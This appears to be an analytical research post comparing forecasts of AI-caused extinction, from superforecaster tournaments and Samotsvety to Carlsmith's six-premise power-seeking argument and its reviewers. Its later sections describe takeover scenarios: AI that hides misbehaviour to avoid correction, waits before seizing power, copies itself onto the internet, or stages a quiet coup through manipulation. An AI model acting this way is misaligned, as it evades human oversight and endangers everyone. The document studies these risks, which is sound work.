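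Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the tournament spread its participants too thinly over 59 questions. The writer Scott Alexander quotes him on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as saying he would have preferred to concentrate on when AGI would become dangerous if it weren't aligned, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman levels. Both are close to questions about the capability stage at which failure would occur. Alexander adds that the tournament had no question about when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive.

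### What participants said when told to assume AGI

The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, this time without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. It asked them for the probability of extinction, assuming that AGI, or transformative AI, had arrived by 2070.

The survey defined AGI as a world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or one that AI had transformed just as profoundly. It defined transformative AI (TAI) by a threshold of 15% growth in world output. The table combines the median answers from Hadshar's posts on risk and on timelines.

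| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Summaries of this survey differ on how much assuming AGI raised the superforecasters' estimate. Both give 1% as the estimate conditional on AGI, but they compare it with different starting points. The tournament report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, compares it with 0.38%, so the estimate less than triples. Hadshar writes that the estimate more than quadrupled, comparing the 1% with the 0.225% that the people who answered the follow-up had given in the tournament. Hadshar's comparison is fairer because both figures come from the same people.

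Even so, the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up asked for "the probability of human extinction" and mentioned no cause. Most respondents probably took the follow-up to be about AI too, as Hadshar does when labelling the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 from all causes is also 1%, so the follow-up answers, read literally, would imply that the arrival of AGI makes no difference to humanity's chances.

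The figures for 2200 are the survey's best evidence about the stage at which forecasters expect failure. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of the risk falls at least thirty years after AGI arrives. For the AI experts, that share is only one seventh. If AGI were dangerous mainly when it first appeared, most of the risk would come early. The superforecasters seem to have had in mind either much later systems or a very slow process, while the experts seem to have been thinking of the first few decades. Some of the later risk may be unrelated to AI, though, since another century also brings more chances of nuclear war.

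In the follow-up survey, the AI experts also gave a median probability of 15% for TAI by 2070, but only 5% for world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. The second question uses the same threshold and allows thirty more years to reach it, so its probability can't be lower than the first. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, with 3.8% and 3%. Respondents apparently took "transformative AI" to mean something more likely than its definition. A conditional estimate that begins "given TAI" may therefore be based on what forecasters took the phrase to mean instead of the stated definition.

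### How much of the risk comes with AGI by 2070

These answers allow a rough split of the tournament's totals. If *a* is the chance of AGI by 2070, *e* the chance of extinction by 2100 if it arrives by then, and *u* the chance of extinction by 2100 if it doesn't, the total is

*T* = *a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

For the superforecasters, *a* × *e* is 13% of 1%, or 0.13 percentage points. Their total is 0.38%, which leaves 0.25 points for worlds in which AGI has not arrived by 2070. Extinction in those worlds would have to come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, from its successors, or from AI that never meets the definition of AGI.

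| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by worlds with AGI by 2070 | 0.13 points | 1.2 points |
| Total, all participants | 0.38% | 3% |
| Share of that total | 34% | 40% |
| Total, follow-up respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Share of that total | 58% | 60% |

The choice of total makes a large difference. With the matching sample, worlds with AGI by 2070 account for most of the risk, and the superforecasters' implied value of *u* is about 0.11%, a ninth of the probability they gave when told to assume AGI. The two groups also divide their risk in almost the same way, although the experts' total is nine times the superforecasters'.

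Some of the remainder, the extinctions "without AGI", could well involve systems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and most newspapers would call AGI. The follow-up's definition of AGI is demanding, and participants expected systems that people would call AGI well before any that met it. According to Hadshar, the tournament also asked when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this about a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, so they thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 than that AI could replace all human labour by 2070.

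The 0.13 points aren't a measure of risk from AGI-level systems either, since AGI is only a condition of the estimate.

Medians also create an arithmetic problem, because they need not multiply or add up as one person's probabilities must. For example, three hypothetical forecasters might each think that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives by 2070.

| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if it arrives | Total risk |
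|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 4% | 9.5% | 0.38% |
| Second forecaster | 13% | 0.5% | 0.065% |
| Third forecaster | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Median | 13% | 1% | 0.38% |

The medians are the same as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the first two gives 0.13%, which seems to leave 0.25 points for other routes to extinction, yet none of the three believes in any other route. The real remainder could likewise be much smaller than it looks, or larger. The same thing happens elsewhere in the tournament. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, against 1% for extinction from all causes, and causes that nobody asked about can explain only part of that gap. (The contradiction over TAI is of another kind. If every respondent had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the medians would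 have come out in that order too.)

Estimates of probabilities this small also depend on the wording of the question. A commenter on Hadshar's post on risk points to a survey of the public in the tournament report, in which the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the phrasing changed. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's own participants. That is plausible, but even a weaker effect could cause substantial error, so a difference between 0.13 and 0.25 points is weak evidence.

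### The short-range forecasts and what they would change

Some of the tournament's questions now have known answers, and the participants' AI forecasts were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
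|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' cost forecast proved too low even earlier. Their median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $63 million.

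The split suggests a limit to how much the superforecasters should raise their estimates of extinction if dangerous systems will come sooner than they thought. Suppose those who answered the follow-up raised their probability of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50% and changed nothing else. Their total probability of extinction would go from 0.225% to about 0.55%. If they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would be 1%, half the AI experts' total. Most of the gap between the groups comes from what they think happens after AGI arrives.

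McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. Alexander thinks that most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and mainly disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe. The follow-up seems to support Alexander, but it told people to assume AGI and did not specify whether superintelligence would follow. Alexander himself guesses that the superforecasters would have split about evenly on that question. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will follow can accept AGI by 2070 and still give a 1% chance of catastrophe, so McCluskey may be right too. If he is, faster progress should also raise the probability of catastrophe given AGI, because a much stronger system would be more likely to follow within the forecast period.

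The results don't show whose long-range estimates to trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions, including some on climate technology, where participants expected too much progress. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of the risk by 2100.

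### What happened when the horizon grew to a thousand years

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risks of AI for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom regard AI risk as a priority.

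The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason they changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

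Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, so the participants' disagreement is mostly about what happens after 2030.

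The sceptics and the concerned group both expect human-level AI this century, so its arrival isn't the source of their disagreement. The institute asked about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. The sceptics therefore expect powerful AI but think it will almost certainly not cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. Even if all the risk they forecast came after powerful AI arrived, their probability of catastrophe given its arrival would be only about 0.13%.

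The groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450. But the two groups gave surprisingly close probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
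| AI displaces humans as the main force | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's probability is more than 160 times the sceptics' by 2100, but only one third higher over a thousand years. The last row also describes a broader event, which includes a major fall in population and a world where people report very low well-being. Both the longer horizon and the broader event bring the groups closer together. The institute says the sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group concentrates it before 2100. If the sceptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly, a little over 2 points of it would fall before 2100. By that rough estimate, the broader event multiplies their probability by about 19 and the longer horizon by about 13.

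The tournament's follow-up survey gives a cleaner test because it varied only the date and kept the event the same. Given AGI by 2070, the AI experts' probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2200, it was a little over twice theirs.

The dispute is partly about stages of capability, though it looks like one about dates. Among its main causes, the institute lists how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in all relevant domains. It says the concerned group expects things to go badly for people once AI far surpasses them. An AI that capable would be a successor to the first human-level AI. A sceptic could agree with all of this and still give 0.12% for this century if they expected the successor to arrive several hundred years later. The institute asks why the sceptics expect such a long gap between powerful AI and AI that replaces humanity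 as the driving force, and says this needs more research.

The long gap is only part of the explanation, because the two groups also differ on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics thought that AI would need both strong physical and cognitive abilities to do severe harm, which is a claim about the stage at which failure would happen. Others thought that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

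### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Its questions on AI catastrophe by 2100 are about as vague on capability as the tournament's. Hadshar quotes them as concerning a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" and gives probabilities of 3.99% for one that reduces the human population by more than 10% and 1.9% for one that reduces it by more than 95%.

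The term "failure-mode" could apply to a superintelligence or to a faulty program in a missile-warning system. It suggests a malfunction, so forecasters may have left out an AI that does exactly what a terrorist asks. The second question is also a poor match for the tournament's definition of extinction, because losing 95% of eight billion people would leave 400 million survivors, while the tournament's definition requires fewer than 5,000.

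Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Metaculus figure for an AI catastrophe was 6% in the summer of 2022, somewhat above Hadshar's, and 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thinks the main thing people learned that year was that AI might come sooner. The increase doesn't confirm this, since forecasters who had become frightened of chatbots would also have raised their estimates. He also reports that Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence very shortly after human-level AI. If so, many of them would see little practical difference between a failure at the human-level stage and one at the superintelligence stage.

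### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group. Most of its members joined because of their records on public forecasting platforms. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, the group published forecasts on questions that include a capability level. Eleven members answered. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

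| Question | Combined forecast | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| TAI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 45–99.5% |

The first question sets APS systems, the agentic and strategically aware AI of Carlsmith's report, as the minimum capability level. It excludes any world in which nuclear war or a weaker AI causes a catastrophe before such systems exist. Most of the forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report or watched a presentation of it, and the group had discussed it section by section, so they probably shared a reasonable understanding of the term.

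The second question uses AGI only as a condition and defines it in nearly the same way as the tournament's follow-up survey. It covers every existential catastrophe caused by AI, including misuse, and sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

The answers are fairly consistent. Multiplying the 73% chance of AGI by 2100 by the 38% chance of catastrophe gives about 28%, close to the 25% for a takeover. The five of the eleven forecasters who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave combined answers of 77% for AGI, 23% for catastrophe and 14% for a takeover. Their first two figures multiply to about 18%, again slightly above the figure for a takeover.

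Some of this agreement is luck, because the calculation takes the risk that the forecasters gave only for AGI by 2070 and applies it to all AGI by 2100. AGI that arrives in 2095 would leave people longer to prepare, so it may well be safer. The 28% is also pushed up because it covers a broader event than the 25% and has no deadline, while the 25% includes takeovers by APS systems that fall short of AGI. A straight line between the group's two forecasts for the arrival of AGI gives about a 52% chance by 2070. Multiplying that by 38% gives a risk of roughly 20% from AGI by 2070, compared with 25% for takeover by 2100. The 5-point difference is not the risk from later or weaker systems, because the two figures are for different events.

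The word "barring" also makes the 25% a conditional estimate, slightly higher than the unconditional one. If TAI and AGI mean about the same thing here, the difference between 81% and 73% implies roughly a 10% chance that some catastrophe happens first. A similar correction would lower the 25% to between 22% and 23%.

Another set of Samotsvety forecasts shows how much the definition of AGI matters. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, almost the same probability it had given four months earlier for AGI by 2042. The January definition required only a system that could pass a demanding conversational test against a very capable human with access to experts. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may explain some of the change. But a reader who applied the 38% to AGI as defined in January might be applying it to a much less capable system than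 the forecasters had assumed.

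## Estimates multiplied out from a chain of premises

The concept of APS systems in Samotsvety's takeover question comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. He splits the path to catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. A chain like this is more informative about the stage of failure than a single percentage, because each premise describes part of what happens. Carlsmith also describes in detail how he pictures the failure, although he doesn't divide the risk between early systems and their successors.

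### The six premises

All six premises concern the period before 2070. "Unintended" power-seeking here means an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't want, because of a problem with its objectives.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build APS systems, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
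| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power this way, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

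Carlsmith calls the resulting 5% highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and those caused by misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. It also leaves out power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, including those caused by systems that fall short of the APS definition. He would add a percentage point or two for this last group as a whole, an addition he calls unprincipled, and weaker systems account for only part of it.

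In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Setting the first premise to 100% would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so expecting APS systems sooner probably can't explain the whole change. He must also have become more pessimistic about what happens once they exist, or about scenarios outside the six premises. The new total doesn't show whether that pessimism is about the first APS systems or later ones.

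### How little an APS system has to be able to do

The threshold for "advanced capability" is low. Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring real power include research, persuasion, hacking, engineering and military strategy, and a system needs to excel at only some of them. It must be able to automate those tasks almost fully, though it can consist of many smaller systems working together. An AI that could hack better than any human team, could plan, and understood what it stood to gain would qualify even if it were useless at biology.

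He deliberately set the threshold this low because he would rather include some systems too weak to threaten humanity, even in large numbers, than leave out dangerous ones. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Of the more precise thresholds, he prefers one that is much higher and nearly the same as AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, but he doesn't insist on it because he thinks the threat could arise earlier.

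Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise may be a forecast of something more capable than the APS minimum. Besides his own judgement, he cites Metaculus forecasts of AGI, AI Impacts' survey results on HLMI, and a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gives a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. None of these is a forecast of APS systems. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built a computer model of his argument, and participants in a 2023 workshop on the model warned that most available forecasts are of AGI and that anyone who tries to adjust them for APS systems risks anchoring on the AGI date.

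Researchers disagree about the order in which APS systems, transformative AI and AGI will arrive. According to the workshop's organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett expects AGI first, then APS systems, then transformative AI.

Carlsmith's general reasons for worry also seem to be about more capable systems than the definition requires. His "backdrop picture" is that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, but an APS system doesn't have to be much more intelligent than humans. In a footnote, he concedes that a full version of the picture perhaps requires "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than advanced capability implies.

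This is only a hedged footnote, but it affects the capability stage at which failure would be expected. Someone who fears AI because of the backdrop picture should probably place most of the 5% well above the APS minimum. But part of his argument doesn't depend on that picture. A system that barely meets the definition can still make plans and understand how power would help it carry them out, so it could have a motive to seek power, though it might lack the ability to keep it.

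The minimum can also change when someone else restates the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the relevant systems as able to perform many important tasks at or above human level. The superhuman hacker would fail that test because it is good at too few things. A system that merely matched ordinary professionals at most kinds of work could pass it without having Carlsmith's advanced capability.

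### Where Carlsmith expects the decisive failure

Carlsmith doesn't say which generation of systems he expects to disempower humanity, but his discussion of "correction", in which people notice and stop an AI system's attempt to gain power, suggests a later one. He expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, because these systems are worse at predicting what people will notice. He calls these incidents warning shots.

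As systems improve, he expects fewer warning shots whether or not anyone has solved the problem, because a more capable system can better tell which attempts would fail. People might then wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the early systems had misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough. On this account, most early attempts fail, but later ones may succeed. He also allows that the period of clumsy, visible attempts could be brief or never happen, because seeing the advantages of power and seeing how to avoid getting caught may be closely related skills.

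In 2023, Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems, but some of the researchers she interviewed thought the systems of the day weren't goal-directed enough to show it. If they were right, the good behaviour of those systems was weak evidence about how their successors would behave.

Carlsmith also places the greater danger at the later stage of capability when he discusses takeoff, which he describes as a transition from a lower level, A, to a "much higher and riskier" level, B. The transition could be fast, be faster than past trends would predict, leave one group far ahead of the rest, or be driven by AI that improves AI, but he thinks serious risk can arise without any of these. If capabilities rise gradually, he can imagine increasingly severe failures that people manage to contain, followed by product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. A rapid rise would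 leave less time to learn from level A before facing level B.

Carlsmith is more explicit in his replies to Aschenbrenner, one of the report's reviewers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that correction will be much easier than Carlsmith supposes, because a misaligned APS system would appear in a world already full of other capable AI, including specialised cyber-defence systems. These would help keep it in check, much as competition restrains Amazon or China. Aschenbrenner thinks a takeover would require either a sudden jump in capability or many systems that all deceive people in the same way for years.

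Carlsmith answers that humanity could lose power to many competing systems, just as chimpanzees have lost it to humans although no single human rules the world. He also says the defences Aschenbrenner describes are mostly "a temporary fix if it works at all", assuming that the leading systems keep improving and nobody learns to align them without making them uncompetitive. He comes close to saying that people with good tools might hold off the first APS systems and then lose to later, more capable ones.

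Two of Carlsmith's other scenarios make the capability stage harder to identify. In one, a misaligned system behaves well for a long time after deployment and tries to take power only when other systems have disrupted civilisation enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The system that takes power could then be old and fairly modest in capability. He also suggests, in the exchange with Aschenbrenner, that a system which copied itself onto the internet and began quietly making money might never be corrected, and would become one more problem the world lives with. Several such partial failures could weaken humanity before a stronger system took power.

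### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is small next to the outcome in the fifth. Carlsmith puts a trillion dollars at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Systems near the APS minimum might well do a trillion dollars of damage between them. Permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity would take far more capability, and he gives it only a 40% chance even if the damage has already happened.

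The fifth premise is that "some of this misaligned power-seeking" will scale up "in aggregate", and the wording allows for one generation of systems or several. The systems that did the damage might go on gaining power until people could no longer stop them. Or people might shut those systems down, fail to solve the alignment problem, and lose control to their successors ten years later. A forecaster could give the first generation a 15% chance of taking control and, if it didn't, give its successors a 29% chance. Another could give 2% and 39%. Both would give the fifth premise about 40%, although they disagree sharply about how much of the risk comes from the first generation.

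The time people have between the damage and the disempowerment depends on which reading is right. Aschenbrenner imagines a frightening failure that people contain, followed by a moratorium during which more specialised AI helps solve alignment. Carlsmith replies that the failing system would have to be dangerous enough to make the whole world halt a very profitable industry, but not dangerous enough to win, and that few capability levels may meet both conditions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another reviewer, makes much the same point about failures that are serious but still correctable.

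If they are right, any system that can do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to take over, and the fourth and fifth premises concern roughly the same generation of systems. Carlsmith's 40% fits this poorly. It leaves a 60% chance that humanity avoids disempowerment by 2070 despite the damage, so he must think a fair range of systems could cause a trillion-dollar disaster without being able to take over. Perhaps he thinks a moratorium would take a much bigger scare than a trillion-dollar disaster.

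One of the two anonymous reviewers gave almost the reverse of his probabilities, with 10% for the damage and 90% for disempowerment if that damage happened. This reviewer expected warning shots and the reactions to them to prevent most large failures, and apparently thought that any they didn't prevent would be nearly unstoppable.

Some takeovers might happen without a trillion-dollar disaster first. Participants in the MTAIR workshop found that this intermediate step fitted several of their scenarios badly. In one, people hand more and more power to a seemingly aligned system, which acquires its resources entirely legally. In another, AI systems carry out a quiet coup, mostly through manipulation and economic pressure. In a third, a system improves so quickly that it takes over before anyone can respond. The participants were also unsure whether money spent on defence should count towards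 the trillion dollars.

A forecaster who applied the fourth premise literally would leave all three out. This could affect both ends of the capability scale, since the slow handover might need only modest systems and the sudden takeover would need extremely capable ones. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument that omits the damage step and uses three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he had already settled on the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

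### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review a draft and give their own probabilities. The last column of the table shows the product of each reviewer's probabilities for every premise after the first, which is the risk implied by their estimates if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070.

| | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Disempowerment, given $1 trillion of damage | Catastrophe by 2070 | Product if APS systems were certain |
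|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | Not given separately | Above 77% | 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 95% | 65% | 57% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 80% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 50% | 12% | 15% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 64% | 9% | 14% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 75% | 2% | 17% |
| Anonymous reviewer A | 90% | 90% | 2% | 3% |
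| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous reviewer B | Above 99% | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% | Not available |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest, and very little of that difference comes from the first premise. The reviewers mostly disagree about what happens once APS systems exist. Some of them may also have been picturing different systems. Thorstad asked for more clarity about how much strategic awareness the definition requires, Lifland also found that part unclear, and reviewer B was hesitant about the definition as a whole. The definition covers everything from systems that barely meet its criteria to superintelligences, and a reviewer picturing a superintelligence has good reason to give the later premises much higher probabilities than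 one picturing a system that barely qualifies.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but says 5% is much too low. He uses a shorter chain of premises, assigning 95% to one about the difficulty of alignment and 95% to catastrophe once people deploy misaligned systems. He expects civilisation to respond so incompetently, even to warning shots, that people would fail at alignment even if it weren't especially hard.

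Soares and Kokotajlo also worried about what some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product even when nothing about the world has changed. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%, so he evidently didn't treat the product as his final answer.

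Carlsmith accepts that this bias is possible, but replies that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can just as easily overlook how many things have to go wrong. In an online discussion of the draft, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which he thought was far too high. Carlsmith answered that most of the risk came from scenarios in which all his premises were true, and that scenarios in which one was false made up no more than about half. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

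Lifland, a forecaster associated with Samotsvety, thought Carlsmith's choice of question biased probability estimates downwards. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might happen, which encourages readers to picture a particular AI system, or group of systems, and estimate its chance of success. Lifland would rather ask how humanity might reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that could disempower it. He compares this to a board-game player aiming for a strong position instead of trying not to lose. Surviving the first APS systems wouldn't be enough if someone else could build a more dangerous one the following year. So, as Lifland suspects, a reader who pictures only the first systems will probably underestimate the chance of failure by 2070, even if their estimate for those systems is right.

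Carlsmith replied that asking how likely the future is to go really well would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse of aligned AI or a mediocre future for civilisation. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. He seems right, and his point doesn't depend on whether those situations would be good.

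The MTAIR participants shared some of this concern. They thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism because the failure of any one premise is enough to save humanity. But they didn't want to replace it with a structure in which humanity survives only if everything goes right, because that would be biased towards pessimism.

### If the first premise is already true

When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, he thought AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. The first premise requires only one affordable kind of system that meets the definition, so by 2026 it was reasonable to ask whether such a system already existed.

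The planning condition is easy to meet. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A system that plans only when given a task can also qualify. The AI agents that companies were selling by 2026, which break a task into steps and carry them out, would probably qualify.

The requirement of strategic awareness excludes AlphaGo, which models only the game of Go. Carlsmith's informal test is whether a system's models would let it answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A modern chatbot can write a competent answer, but the system must also use this knowledge when it makes its own plans, and the answer alone isn't enough to establish whether it does.

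Tests of AI at persuasion, hacking or research can easily be misread when judging the remaining criterion, advanced capability. A system must outperform the best humans, so beating the average hacker or scientist may not be enough. It must also do so across nearly the whole task. A system that wins short written debates against champions has shown superhuman ability at only part of persuasion, because a political campaign also involves choosing whom to persuade and keeping their support for months. But a system needs to excel at only some of these tasks, so being weak at research wouldn't disqualify a superhuman hacker. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control, but this doesn't rule out APS systems, because Carlsmith deliberately included some that aren't threatening.

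Someone who decides that APS systems exist should set the first premise to 100%. Carlsmith's original product then rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. Wallace's rises to 17%, more than twice Carlsmith's, because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. His original total was low almost entirely because he expected APS systems to arrive late, so he and Garfinkel had very different views of the danger despite both giving 2% or less. Reviewer A's product barely changes, because that reviewer already thought APS systems very likely.

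Changing only the probability of the first premise is too simple, however, because the reviewers estimated the later premises without knowing when APS systems would arrive. If the first ones arrived by 2026, people would have more than forty years to build far more capable successors before the 2070 deadline, which should raise the probability of disempowerment by then. But each year in which APS systems exist and do no great harm is some evidence that systems barely meeting the definition are manageable. Both considerations shift the remaining risk towards later systems. Anyone who decides that a fairly unimpressive system met the definition may also need to revise their estimates of the other five premises, if they had a more capable kind of system in mind when they made them.

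### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, work in the opposite direction in *AI Survival Stories*. Their argument for doom has only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen:

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
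- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- With alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The philosophers treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. They estimate each layer's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If those chances are *t*, *c*, *a* and *o*, the probability of doom is

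*P* = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% probability of doom, and a chance of about 68% for each layer lowers it to 1%. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these survival stories to rule out a significant risk. Since 68% doesn't sound like extreme confidence, their conclusion depends on their objections to the individual stories and doesn't follow from the formula alone. They argue, for example, that a ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each stand to gain by breaking it, and that powerful AI would probably come into conflict with people over scarce resources.

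If this structure biases estimates, it does so in the opposite direction from the one that worries Lifland's opponents, because every additional survival story lowers the probability of doom. Soares thinks survival requires several things to go right together, and would presumably object to treating any single layer as sufficient.

 Carlsmith's chain has the same feature, since each extra premise is another chance for humanity to escape.

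The philosophers define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. This sets a minimum based on the danger, so it doesn't specify how capable such a system would be. They describe two very different ways of reaching that minimum. AI might improve itself until it is superintelligent, or companies might build millions of human-level systems and put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. In the second case, the threat would come from the systems' number and position. The definition also covers AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, a case that Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out.

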